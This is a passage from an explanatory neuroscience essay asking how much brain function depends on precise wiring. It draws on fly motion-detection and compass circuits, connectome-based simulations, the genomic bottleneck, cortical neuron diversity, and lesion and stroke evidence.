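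Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, worked out how one T4 cell approximates a multiplication. In the dark, Mi9 steadily releases a transmitter that opens channels in the T4 cell's membrane. Current leaks out through them, so excitation has little effect. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction first silences Mi9. The channels close, and the cell's electrical resistance rises to about 147 per cent of its starting value. By Ohm's law,

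voltage = current × resistance

so when excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 arrives a moment later, the same current changes the voltage by about half as much again. The cell responds strongly only when the release from inhibition and the excitation coincide.

Groschner and colleagues then used genetic methods to remove most of these channels from T4 cells. Normal T4 cells responded to motion 60 degrees away from their preferred direction at 73 per cent of their maximum. Without the channels, they responded at 90 per cent, so they distinguished directions less well. The flies turned too strongly when they saw moving bright edges, and had trouble keeping a dark bar in front of them as they walked.

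Deletion tests give more mixed results. When researchers blocked all T4 and T5 cells, flies stopped turning to follow a moving scene, and blocking Mi1 almost abolished responses to bright edges. But one study that Borst and colleagues cite found that blocking Mi9 or Mi4 had no effect on the flies' directional behaviour. Borst and colleagues warn that such a result can occur because the block did not work or because the experimenter chose a stimulus for which the cell was unimportant. In *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, blocking either C2 or C3 made T4 cells less selective for direction, and blocking both had a larger effect.

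These experiments silence a whole type of cell across the eye, so they show that the fly needs that type, but not that it needs any individual cell. Each of about 750 columns in the fly's visual system contains one T4 cell of each subtype. Large cells later in the pathway add up signals from many columns, so losing a single T4 cell would barely change the total.

A T4 cell's exact shape also matters less than one might expect from its wiring. In *Homotypic dendritic interactions constrain growth and receptor distribution in Drosophila T4 neurons* (2026), Özmen, Drummond and colleagues killed nearly all of the roughly 3,000 T4 cells on one side of the brain during development, leaving a few isolated survivors. The survivors' dendrites grew too large and carried more receptors over a wider area, but they mostly kept their normal orientation, and the cells still responded selectively to motion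 in their preferred direction.

### A compass with very few parts

The fly's ring of heading cells lies in a doughnut-shaped structure that researchers divide into 16 slices. The bump of activity on this ring must stay in place when the fly stands still and move by the right amount when it turns, even in the dark.

Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, explain how the bump moves. The active compass cells excite two sets of shift cells, one on each side of the brain. The left set sends its axons back to the ring slightly clockwise of where its input came from, and the right set sends them slightly anticlockwise. When the fly turns left, the left set becomes more active and excites the compass cells just clockwise of the bump, so the bump moves clockwise. When the fly turns right, the right set moves the bump anticlockwise in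 the same way.

The offset connections are essential because if the shift cells returned their signals to the slices they came from, a turn would strengthen the bump without moving it. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, experimenters made the bump jump by briefly stimulating shift cells while a fly was walking straight. The fly typically turned to compensate, and in 40 per cent of trials the turn brought the bump back to where it had been.

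Holding the bump still is harder with so few cells. Theorists had assumed that only a large ring could do it well, because in a small one the bump would slide towards a few favoured positions. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, found otherwise. In their model, the connection between two cells depends on the angle between the headings they prefer:

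connection = J_I + J_E × cos(angle)

J_I is negative, so every cell inhibits every other to some extent. J_E sets how strongly cells with similar headings support each other. With six cells, each prefers a heading 60 degrees from the next, and equal activity in two neighbours represents the heading halfway between their preferred ones. The bump can rest at any angle if J_E is exactly 2.4, 4 or 12, but drifts to certain fixed headings if J_E is 3 or 6.

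A network of six cells can therefore do the work of a much larger one, but only if its connections are finely tuned. Noorman and colleagues found that it is sensitive to noise and to small tuning errors. Real flies seem to cope with both, since in recordings from flies walking in darkness, the bump usually moved very little while a fly stood still and showed no sign of favouring particular headings.

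The fly does this with cells that differ from one another. In 12 shift cells that Turner-Evans and colleagues recorded, fast turns in the preferred direction raised the firing rate by an average of 5.6 spikes per second compared with turns the other way, with a standard deviation of 3.7 between cells. Some of the wiring also depends on experience. According to *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity*, the position of the bump relative to a landmark is arbitrary and differs from fly to fly, because the synapses that link what the fly sees to its compass change.

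### Predicting feeding from a wiring diagram

If a function depends on specific connections, a map of those connections should help predict which cells serve it. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues tested this with a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them. They simulated about 127,400 neurons from an adult fly's brain and gave them all the same simple properties. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires when its voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest. The neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, which a computer program predicted from images of their synapses. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

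When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. In the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons made the right motor neuron fire in all 100 runs, compared with one run in 100 after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths.

Shiu and colleagues then activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in the model and in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the other 95 types also did, although the model predicted that they would not.

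The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But most types have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87 per cent. The stronger evidence is that 91 per cent of the types the model picked out affected the proboscis, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. Across all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent excluding this experiment.

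Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding on weak sugar but would not stop feeding on strong sugar. Live flies behaved as predicted in both cases.

The model's failures suggest what the wiring diagram leaves out. A cell type called Phantom makes live flies extend the proboscis, but had no such effect in the model. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and may work by silencing another inhibitory cell that normally suppresses the feeding circuit. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so Phantom had nothing to silence. The model also missed Usnea, which seems to use neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act more slowly and over longer distances than ordinary transmitters. Finally,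 the model predicted that flies would need six particular cell types to respond to water. Silencing any one of five reduced the response, but silencing the sixth, G2N-1, did not.

The model had a good deal of redundancy. Forty-seven neurons that responded to sugar could each drive the motor neuron alone, but only 14 of them reduced its firing by at least a fifth when silenced one at a time. Silencing had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak. These neurons have specific roles because of their connections, yet the circuit can do without most of them individually.

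### When wiring needs help from training

Identical neurons were enough to predict feeding, but detecting motion depends on differences in timing. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, therefore let each type of neuron have its own response speed and resting voltage. Their model of the fly's visual system has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They fixed the wiring and trained the remaining 734 parameters, including synapse strengths, until the network could estimate motion in film clips. They used no recordings of neural activity.

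They trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of real flies. These versions correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark, and that T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of moving bright and dark edges. With the correct wiring but random values for its other parameters, the model still predicted preferences for light or dark, but it predicted responses to direction poorly. Predictions were also poor when the network was trained with only a rough map of which cell types connect to which.

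Giving the four T4 subtypes the same trained properties did not make the predictions worse, which supports the idea that they differ only in their connections. But the wiring and the task together still allowed several solutions. The T4 cells for upward motion preferred upward motion in some trained versions, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The versions with the correct preference performed slightly better at the task than the others. The cells preferred downward motion when Mi4 and Mi9 had exchanged their preferences for light and dark.

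According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, however, Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin found that cell types sharing some inputs did not necessarily respond alike in living flies. Clandinin says that models based on wiring can give a "sketch" of what a brain area does but are unreliable in finer detail. Connectomes also omit electrical synapses, through which current passes directly between cells.

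In *Centralized brain networks underlie body part coordination during grooming*, Özdil, Arreguit and colleagues (2024) used similar methods to look for cells with an unknown role. To clean one antenna, a fly tilts its head, lifts the other antenna out of the way and sweeps both forelegs over the target. When the researchers fixed flies' heads in place or removed their forelegs or antennae, the remaining parts still moved together, so the coordination does not depend on feeling the other parts move.

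Researchers built a network of 827 neurons from the connectome and trained 30 versions to reproduce the movements of real flies. In the versions they analysed most closely, a slightly stronger touch on one antenna made the network fully select the movement for cleaning that side. Neurons in one group amplified this small difference by exciting one another, while inhibitory neurons called c23 suppressed the competing movement.

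John (2026), in *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that the model identified ten types of neuron and that the researchers tested c23 in live flies. When they activated these cells with light, grooming stopped almost immediately, as the model had predicted. Özdil calls c23 "essential" for grooming, but this experiment shows only that activating c23 can stop it. To show that grooming needs c23, researchers would have to silence the cells. *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming* reports that silencing three other inhibitory neurons, which control the legs, reduced grooming and put the leg joints in the wrong positions.

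The grooming model also did not use the mapped fly's exact wiring. Özdil and colleagues found differences between the left and right sides of the brain, some of them probably errors in the map, and evened them out before training. The model's success is therefore better evidence that it matters which neurons connect, and roughly how strongly, than that every synapse matters.

### Whether larger brains work the same way

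One objection is that all these systems are unusual. The fly has about 139,000 neurons, and a human has some 600,000 times as many. Many of the fly's neurons are "identified", meaning that a researcher can find the same cell in another fly by its position, shape and connections. Shiu and colleagues mention a grooming neuron, aBN1, that occurs exactly once in each half of the brain. Researchers cannot match a particular cortical cell in one mouse to its counterpart in another. The owl's and finch's circuits belong to larger brains, but each is specialised for a task that the animal must perform with exceptional precision. Precise circuits may have evolved for a few old or demanding tasks, and the cortex may work differently.

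The mammalian retina is evidence against part of this objection. It separates signals about light and dark, as the fly's visual system does, and some of its cells detect the direction of motion. In 2011 Kevin Briggman, Moritz Helmstaedter and Winfried Denk traced the wiring behind this motion detection in a mouse. Starburst cells have branches that extend in all directions, and each branch responds best to motion outwards along its length. A cell that prefers rightward motion receives inhibition mainly from starburst branches that point left. Mammalian circuits can therefore depend on which branch of a cell makes a connection, even when there are thousands of cells of the same type.

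The retina shows that precise wiring is not limited to small brains. But it is an early sensory stage with a well-defined job, so it does not show that the cortex is precisely wired too. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* notes that the cortex of mice, cats, ferrets and monkeys also has cells that detect direction. But similar responses are only weak evidence of similar wiring.

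Some animals may locate sounds with much less precise wiring than the owl's. In 2001 David McAlpine and colleagues reported that many neurons in the guinea pig respond best to differences in arrival time between the ears that are larger than its head can produce. Those neurons cannot form a map of directions like the owl's. The guinea pig could instead compare the total activity of two broad groups of cells, one on each side of the brain.

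## How much of the wiring is specified, and whether exact wiring matters

The owl's and the fly's circuits work because particular axons reach particular cells. The instructions for building a brain start with the genome, and the human genome is far too small to list every connection.

### What a genome has room for

DNA has four letters, so each base pair holds 2 bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 6.2 billion bits. A list of the brain's wiring would have to name the receiving neuron for every synapse, and picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. With some 10¹⁴ synapses, the list would need

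10¹⁴ × 36 = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

which is nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Smaller animals have much less wiring to list.

| Animal | Bits in the genome | Neurons | Synapses | Bits to list the synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2 × 10⁸ | 302 | About 7,000 | 6 × 10⁴ |
| Fruit fly | 3.6 × 10⁸ | 166,691 | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
| Human | 6.2 × 10⁹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ |

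The fly's neuron count comes from Berg, Beckett and colleagues' map of a male's brain and nerve cord (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025), and the synapse count from Januszewski and Jain (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026). The fly's full wiring list would take only about six times as many bits as its genome holds. A shorter list, recording which neurons connect but not by how many synapses, would cover 25.6 million pairs and take 0.44 billion bits, a little more than the genome's 0.36 billion. The true figures are higher because the map leaves out about 60 per cent of the contacts that the software detected, those with at least one side on a fragment that nobody has assigned to a neuron.

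Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called this constraint the "genomic bottleneck" in 2019. Most of a human brain's wiring must come from learning, chance, and rules that apply to many cells at once. Zador was mainly interested in the rules. Many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, before they have learned much, so the rules alone must produce working circuits.

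A short rule can produce an exact structure, so the argument does not show that the wiring is imprecise. If two sheets have a million cells each, and every cell in the first connects to the cell at the same position in the second, a list of the connections would take 20 million bits, but the rule fits in a sentence.

Frogs and newts have a similar rule. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut their optic nerves and turned their eyes upside down. The nerve fibres grew back to the parts of the brain they had originally served. The animals then lunged downwards at food above them and never learned to correct the mistake. Sperry proposed that chemical labels guide each fibre to its target. Biologists later found molecules whose concentration changes steadily across the eye and across the brain area that receives its fibres. A handful of genes can produce two such gradients at right angles, which give every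 point its own combination of concentrations.

Learning and development can also make wiring more exact after a random start. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists discover the brain’s memory center starts “full” and prunes itself down*, describes a study of the hippocampus, a region that handles memory. Its connections start dense and random, and pruning turns them into a structured network as the animal grows.

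Some of the fruit fly's wiring seems to depend on chance, even though its genome could hold much of the list of connections. In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues studied the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells. Each cell receives input from about seven fibres, and the team found no pattern in which smells those fibres signalled. Later wiring maps showed some bias towards food smells, but much of the mixing still looks random.

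### Whether cortical neurons are alike

Repeating the same circuit many times could reduce the information a genome needs to specify a brain. In 1957 Vernon Mountcastle reported that cells along a line perpendicular to the surface of a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He later proposed that the whole cortex consists of such columns, all built to one basic plan, and that areas differ mainly in where their inputs come from and where their outputs go.

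Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested part of this idea by redirecting fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that responded to lines at particular tilts, although their arrangement was less orderly than in visual cortex. The ferrets also reacted as if they had seen lights when only the rewired pathway could detect them. One area can therefore do much of what another does if it receives the right input early enough.

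In 2023, researchers compiling brain atlases sorted cells by which genes were active and reported about 5,300 types in the mouse brain and 3,300 in the human brain. Most of this variety is outside the cortex, in older regions such as the brainstem, so it does not directly contradict Mountcastle's proposal. A 2018 study by Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues is more relevant because it compared two distant areas of mouse cortex. The areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one of them. The basic plan therefore seems to vary from area to area.

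Wiring rules can also be shorter if they refer to cell types instead of individual neurons. Berg and colleagues sorted the fly's neurons into 11,691 types, with an average of about 14 neurons each. A table with a yes or no for every ordered pair of types would take 137 million bits, more than a third of the fly's genome. The mouse has fewer known types, with about 13,000 neurons in each, and a larger genome, so a similar table would take up only about half a per cent of its genome. But the table would not specify which of the 13,000 or so similar cells in a type should receive a connection. That would have to depend on the cells' positions, chance and learning.

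### What differences between neurons are good for

Even neurons of the same type vary. Dahmen, Hutt and colleagues argue in *How Heterogeneity Shapes Dynamics and Computation in the Brain* (2025) that no two neurons are identical and that researchers often overlook this variation. Models of the brain usually treat neurons as identical because variety makes the mathematics unwieldy, as the neuroscientist Scott Rich explains in The Transmitter's *Finding neuroheterogeneity's sweet spot* (2026).

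Variety among neurons can help a brain keep track of time. Suppose a neuron's response to a brief pulse fades to 37 per cent of its size every 10 milliseconds. A pulse of size 1 that arrived 20 milliseconds ago then leaves a response of 0.14, and so does a pulse of size 0.37 that arrived 10 milliseconds ago. A brain with only this kind of neuron could not tell the two pulses apart, however many it had. A neuron that takes 50 milliseconds to fade by the same proportion would still have a response of 0.67 from the older pulse and 0.30 from the newer one, so a brain with both kinds could distinguish them.

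*Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks* (2026) confirms this advantage in networks without feedback. The advantage shrinks when the units connect back to one another, because loops of identical units can produce a similar range of timescales. Cortical neurons have many such loops, so they may need less built-in variety than the simple example suggests.

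Differences between neurons can also change how a network processes signals. In *Neural heterogeneity controls computations in spiking neural networks*, Gast, Solla and Kennedy (2024) contrast neurons with a computer's units, which are alike. In their model, variety among inhibitory neurons affected which signals passed through the network, and variety among excitatory neurons affected how well the network encoded and decoded information.

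The Transmitter reports that theorists now think the right amount of variety among neurons can help memory storage, though they used to consider it purely harmful. *Maximizing Memory Capacity in Heterogeneous Networks* calculates how much networks like Hopfield's can store when their neurons vary. Capacity generally falls if neurons differ in how often they are active or in how many inputs they receive, but a network can keep its full capacity if these two properties are correlated.

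Variety among neurons can be useful without a specific circuit. If a network needs only a wide range of timescales, it may not matter which neurons are slow and which are fast. The memory result depends more on the wiring, because each neuron's number of inputs has to suit its level of activity. Swapping a busy neuron with a quiet one would upset that match and could reduce how much the network can store.

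### Neurons that serve several functions

Cortical neurons also differ in what they respond to, and many respond to several things at once. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (*Nature*, 2026), Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed recordings of more than 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice turned a wheel to centre an image on a screen for a reward. If cortical neurons were specialists, their patterns of response should have fallen into separate groups.

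Neurons' response patterns formed distinct groups only in the primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the patterns formed "an undefined blob", and most cells responded to several aspects of the task. Regions still differed on average. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, adds that neurons rarely duplicated one another's behaviour.

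Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the study, argues that such mixtures make a brain more flexible. Suppose an animal has to pick out red circles and black squares but ignore red squares and black circles. Let x be the response of a neuron that fires only for red, and y that of a neuron that fires only for circles. No weighted sum of x and y, compared with a threshold, can solve the task. A third neuron, z, which fires only for red circles, makes it easy:

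x + y − 2z

This sum is 0 for red circles and black squares, and 1 for red squares and black circles. With enough different mixtures, a brain can learn many such tasks just by changing how it reads the same population of neurons.

Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist who helped collect the data, told The Transmitter that a less structured cortex is easier to build because axons do not need precise targets. Random connections would give each neuron a different mixture of inputs without detailed instructions from the genome. But exact wiring can also produce mixed responses, as in Cowan and Winograd's error-correcting networks, so the recordings do not show that the connections are random.

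The neurons rarely duplicated one another, which also counts against the simplest statistical picture, in which a population consists of many copies of the same signal. Two neurons with different mixtures are not interchangeable, although the population may still function without either if others carry overlapping information. However, the mice performed only one task, and a neuron that seemed to have a general role might have a narrower one in something the experiment did not test.

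### How far two flies agree

Two maps published in 2026 extend the fly's wiring diagram from the brain to the nerve cord, which controls its legs and wings. The female map appeared in *Nature* in June. Its makers estimated each neuron's influence on others by simulating how signals would spread through the connections. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, most neurons that control a body part receive their strongest connections from sensory neurons in that part. Weaker, long-range connections link these local loops.

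Rachel Wilson, one of the researchers, finds it puzzling that the brain's cognitive regions affect behaviour so much when their connections to the loops are weak and widely spread. The fly may combine both pictures, with specific local circuits responding to a pooled signal from the brain. But the researchers estimated these influences from anatomy, and according to The Transmitter, researchers have found mismatches between wiring and function in flies and worms.

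The male map, which *Cell* published in September, lets researchers compare the sexes. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5 per cent of the male's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps. The number of cells of each type can also be very consistent. In one family of neurons, excluding those found in only one sex, the male had 199 and the female 201. Other counts vary more. The male had about 900 columns in each half of its visual system, and the female about 800.

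Individual connections vary more than cell types do. In 2024 Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared two earlier maps of female fruit fly brains and found that connections were highly conserved if they had more than ten synapses or supplied more than 1 per cent of a cell's input. Weaker connections were less consistent. Even among eight genetically identical worms of different ages, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues found in 2021 that about 40 per cent of the connections between cells were not consistently present. These connections were mostly weak, so they accounted for a much smaller share of the synapses.

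Some apparent differences between individuals come from the methods used to map them. Berg and colleagues noticed that the male's smell circuits seemed to differ from a female's in the balance of their inputs. A second female resembled the male, so the first female's map was the outlier, probably because of how the tissue was imaged and processed.

The sexes also provide a natural example of rewiring. In females, song-detecting neurons called vpoEN excite a cell type that opens the vaginal plate for mating. Males have vpoEN neurons with no clear difference in shape, but lack the cells that open the plate. Their vpoEN neurons instead connect strongly to one type of P1 neuron, and P1 neurons promote courtship and aggression. A few different connections can therefore send the same signal to circuits for different behaviours. We infer this switch from the wiring, and experiments on living males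 would have to confirm its effect.

### Connection rules in the mouse's visual cortex

Researchers cannot match individual cortical cells between mice, so they look for wiring rules within one animal. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing around 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. The consortium had first recorded how tens of thousands of the neurons in that volume responded while the mouse watched films.

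Many patterns of connection could arise from geometry alone, because two neurons can form a synapse only where the axon of one comes close to the other. In The Transmitter's podcast *The structure-function relationship in cortical networks* (2026), Michael Reimann explains how strongly the shape of neurons constrains the wiring. A specific wiring rule therefore has to predict which of the cells within reach receive a synapse.

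Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that excitatory neurons in the MICrONS data were more likely to connect if they responded to similar visual features, even after accounting for how close their axons and dendrites came to each other. This held within and between layers of the cortex, and between visual areas. Cells that received input from the same neuron had even more similar responses than this rule for pairs would predict.

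In the same project, Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues traced the outputs of all the inhibitory neurons in a sample of 1,352 cells. Many of these neurons favoured certain kinds of excitatory cell over other kinds mixed in among the favoured ones. One group specialised in inhibiting other inhibitory cells. The cortex's inhibitory wiring is therefore more selective than it would be if each axon connected to whatever was nearby.

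These rules are specific but probabilistic. If similar cells connect more often than dissimilar ones, many different sets of connections could follow the rule equally well. The pattern would survive a reshuffle of connections among equally similar cells, though not a complete reshuffle. The MICrONS map shows that cortical wiring is far from uniformly random, but it does not establish that the cortex's function depends on any particular synapse.

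### Rewiring models of the fly

The fly maps let researchers run the rewiring test on a computer. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) used the fly vision model that Lappalainen and colleagues had trained to detect motion. He compared the real wiring with two alternatives that had the same neurons and the same number of connections. One connected neurons at random. The other was a degree-preserving graph, in which every neuron keeps its number of inputs and outputs. To make it, a program repeatedly picks two connections, a to b and c to d, and replaces them with a to d and c to b.

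Each network was trained to identify the direction of a moving edge. Dhiman first started both the real and the random network from settings that earlier training had adapted to the real wiring. After five training steps, the real network had smaller errors and was much less active. He then started both networks from the same new random settings, and finally replaced the random graph with the degree-preserving one. The table gives the altered network's result minus the real network's after five steps.

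| Starting settings | Altered wiring | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the real wiring | Random | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Fresh | Random | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Fresh | Degree-preserving | 0.0003 | −0.011 |

The first comparison favoured the real wiring because the settings already suited it. With fresh settings, its advantage in error disappeared, as did most of its advantage in activity. The rest of the activity advantage disappeared when each altered neuron kept its original number of connections. Tests with five degree-preserving graphs gave nearly the same result.

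The corrected comparison is still a weak test of whether wiring matters. Dhiman made only about one swap for every six connections, and since each swap alters two connections, roughly 70 per cent would have stayed in place. Training was also very short, at five or ten steps, and the errors were about 0.52. If the program averaged the error over the two coordinates of the direction, as such programs usually do, a network that always output zero would have scored 0.5. The networks may therefore have learned almost nothing, in which case any benefit from better wiring was unlikely to show up.

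Jin, Zhu and colleagues trained their networks for much longer and reached the opposite conclusion in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). Their model, FlyGM, uses a map of a female fly's brain to control a simulated body. The mapped connections stay fixed, but training sets how each neuron responds to its inputs, how signals from the body enter the network, and how the network's output moves the body. The networks first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved by trial and error. The table gives the networks' average error in direction, in degrees.

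| Network | Slow, straight walk | Faster walk with the sharpest turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring and synapse strengths | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random wiring | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

In the rewired and random networks, all connections had the same strength and none was inhibitory, so they are best compared with the simplified version of the real wiring. On the sharpest turn, this version was off by 11.0 degrees and the rewired network by 13.6, so about half of the full model's advantage over the rewired network came from information about the strength and sign of synapses. The real wiring still helped in every condition that Jin and colleagues tested.

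Their result shows that more than each neuron's number of connections matters, but the additional factor may not be the exact wiring. Rewiring also changes which types of cell connect, and breaks up groups of neurons that mostly connect to one another. A closer test of exact wiring would shuffle connections only among cells of the same type, and in the visual system it would also have to keep each cell's inputs close to its position. Neither Dhiman nor Jin and colleagues did this.

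### What training can hide

A network can perform well because of its wiring or because training made up for the wrong wiring. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and colleagues gave an extreme example of the second case. They connected a model of the 302 neurons of a roundworm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly. Signals from 148 sensors on the fly's body reached the worm's sensory neurons through random connections, and an artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. After training, the fly walked realistically.

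Brunton released the work about two weeks after the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and showed it controlling a virtual body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used training to connect the brain to the body. Philip Shiu, who led the feeding study and is now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result was not a full copy of a fly.

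Training can succeed with the wrong wiring because a trained output can combine the signals it receives in many ways. With 100 neurons whose activity varies in different ways, a weighted sum can match any 100 chosen moments of a leg's movement exactly, since there are 100 weights to adjust. The neurons only have to produce enough variety, so their connections need not have anything to do with walking. Brunton and colleagues argued that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

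*The digital sphinx* did not test that claim, and its reviewers asked for runs with random and shuffled wiring. Two reviewers noted that a worm moves rhythmically, so its circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm for the fly's legs. One reviewer doubted that worm wiring would do as well at other tasks, such as navigating by sight. The sphinx shows that realistic walking is poor evidence that a model's wiring is correct, but it does not show that wiring is irrelevant to every behaviour.

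Some of the damage in FlyGM's rewired networks was also hard to see after training. The degree-preserving networks, which were trained separately, could still follow a straight course with an error of less than 8 degrees. A researcher who checked only whether the fly could walk, not how accurately it kept its direction, might have seen little difference.

Predictions about individual cells are harder to get right by training alone. Training did not make Lappalainen and colleagues' model predict individual cells accurately when it had only a rough map of which cell types connect. Shiu and colleagues' feeding model could compensate even less for shuffled connections because it had only one adjustable number.

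## What damage and small disturbances show about robustness

Experimenters can rewire a simulated brain however they like, but in living brains they have mostly relied on the deletion test. For a long time, its results seemed to favour the statistical picture.

### Lashley's rats

Karl Lashley, who told von Neumann's audience in 1948 that nobody finds precision in organisms, had spent much of the previous three decades cutting out parts of rats' brains. He typically removed some of the cortex, let the rat recover and counted its errors as it learned a maze. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that errors increased with the amount of cortex removed, most steeply in the hardest maze, but depended little on which part he removed.

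He called the first finding mass action and derived the principle of equipotentiality from the second. This principle holds that any intact part of certain brain areas can carry out the functions of the whole area, though perhaps less efficiently. He applied both ideas to complex learning, not to every ability. His experiments showed that rats permanently lose the ability to recognise patterns if the whole visual cortex is destroyed, although a remnant of about a sixtieth could be enough to preserve it.

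Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. A larger lesion destroys more of these senses, so errors would rise with its size even if every area were specialised. Suppose a maze has eight junctions, and each of four senses depends on its own quarter of the cortex and can identify the correct path at a random half of the junctions. Where no sense helps, the rat guesses. An intact rat averages 0.25 errors per run. With one quarter of the cortex gone it averages 0.5, with two gone 1, with three gone 2 and with all four gone 4. Errors rise with the amount of cortex removed (mass action) and don't depend on which quarters are missing (equipotentiality), even though no area can do another's job.

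Lashley responded by blinding rats before they learned the maze. In 1943 he reported that these rats lost the habit when he removed their visual cortex, although they could not have been using sight. The visual cortex must therefore contribute something besides vision, and Hunter's argument can't be the whole explanation. But the result would be the same whether the area had two specialised jobs or could do any job.

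Results differ for tasks with only one good solution. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues put rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden below the surface. Rats without a hippocampus had great trouble learning the platform's position from landmarks around the room, but they swam straight to it when they could see it. Rats with damage only to the cortex above the hippocampus learned the hidden position. The effects of removing a part depend on the task, as they did with the games on Jonas and Kording's simulated chip.

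### Large losses without symptoms and small ones with them

Parkinson's disease kills midbrain cells that release dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to start and control movements. The usual estimate is that stiffness and slowness appear only after more than half of these cells have died. A 2010 review by Hsiao-Chun Cheng, Christina Ulane and Robert Burke estimated that the loss at that point is closer to 30 per cent, beyond what normal ageing causes, but found more damage to the cells' axon endings. On either estimate, patients lose a large part of the system before they notice these symptoms.

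Some of this tolerance needs no repair or learning. The axon endings that release dopamine also take it back up, so

dopamine level ∝ release ÷ removal

If half the dopamine nerve endings die, release and removal both fall by half, so the dopamine level stays about the same. Brian Bergstrom and Paul Garris found evidence of this in 2003 in rats with damaged dopamine cells. Dopamine spreads through the tissue, so a surviving ending can supply the targets of a dead neighbour. Once the gaps between endings become too large, the level falls. The decline is therefore less gradual than in a population of noisy neurons whose signals are averaged, where each lost neuron makes the result slightly less accurate.

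Other functions have no such reserve. Fibres from the motor cortex run close together deep in the brain, and a stroke there less than 1.5 centimetres across can paralyse one side of the body. In 1892 Jules Dejerine described a man who, after a stroke, could still speak, recognise objects and write, but could no longer read, even his own handwriting. The stroke had cut his brain's language areas off from visual input.

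Known cases of small brain injuries with serious effects are a biased sample, because people see a neurologist when something goes wrong. Megan Leary and Jeffrey Saver estimated that in 1998 about 770,000 people in the United States had strokes with symptoms, while blocked vessels caused about nine million more strokes that nobody noticed at the time. Most small injuries to the human brain may therefore have no obvious effects. Still, a centimetre of damage in some places can paralyse half the body, which could not happen if the brain's parts were interchangeable.

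Surgeons cut connections on a much larger scale when they sever the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 250 million axons joining the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Tyler Santander, Lukas Volz and colleagues scanned adults after this operation. According to UC Santa Barbara, one surgeon had meant to cut the whole bundle but stopped because an artery was in the way. As little as a centimetre of intact fibres at the back was enough to keep activity in the two halves coordinated and prevent symptoms. Patients with a complete cut had badly disrupted communication between the halves and the usual "split-brain" symptoms.

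The surviving fibres of the callosum mainly connect areas at the back of the brain, so signals between the frontal areas presumably took an indirect route. Communication between the hemispheres can therefore survive the loss of most of the callosum, but not all of it.

### A backup on the other side of the brain

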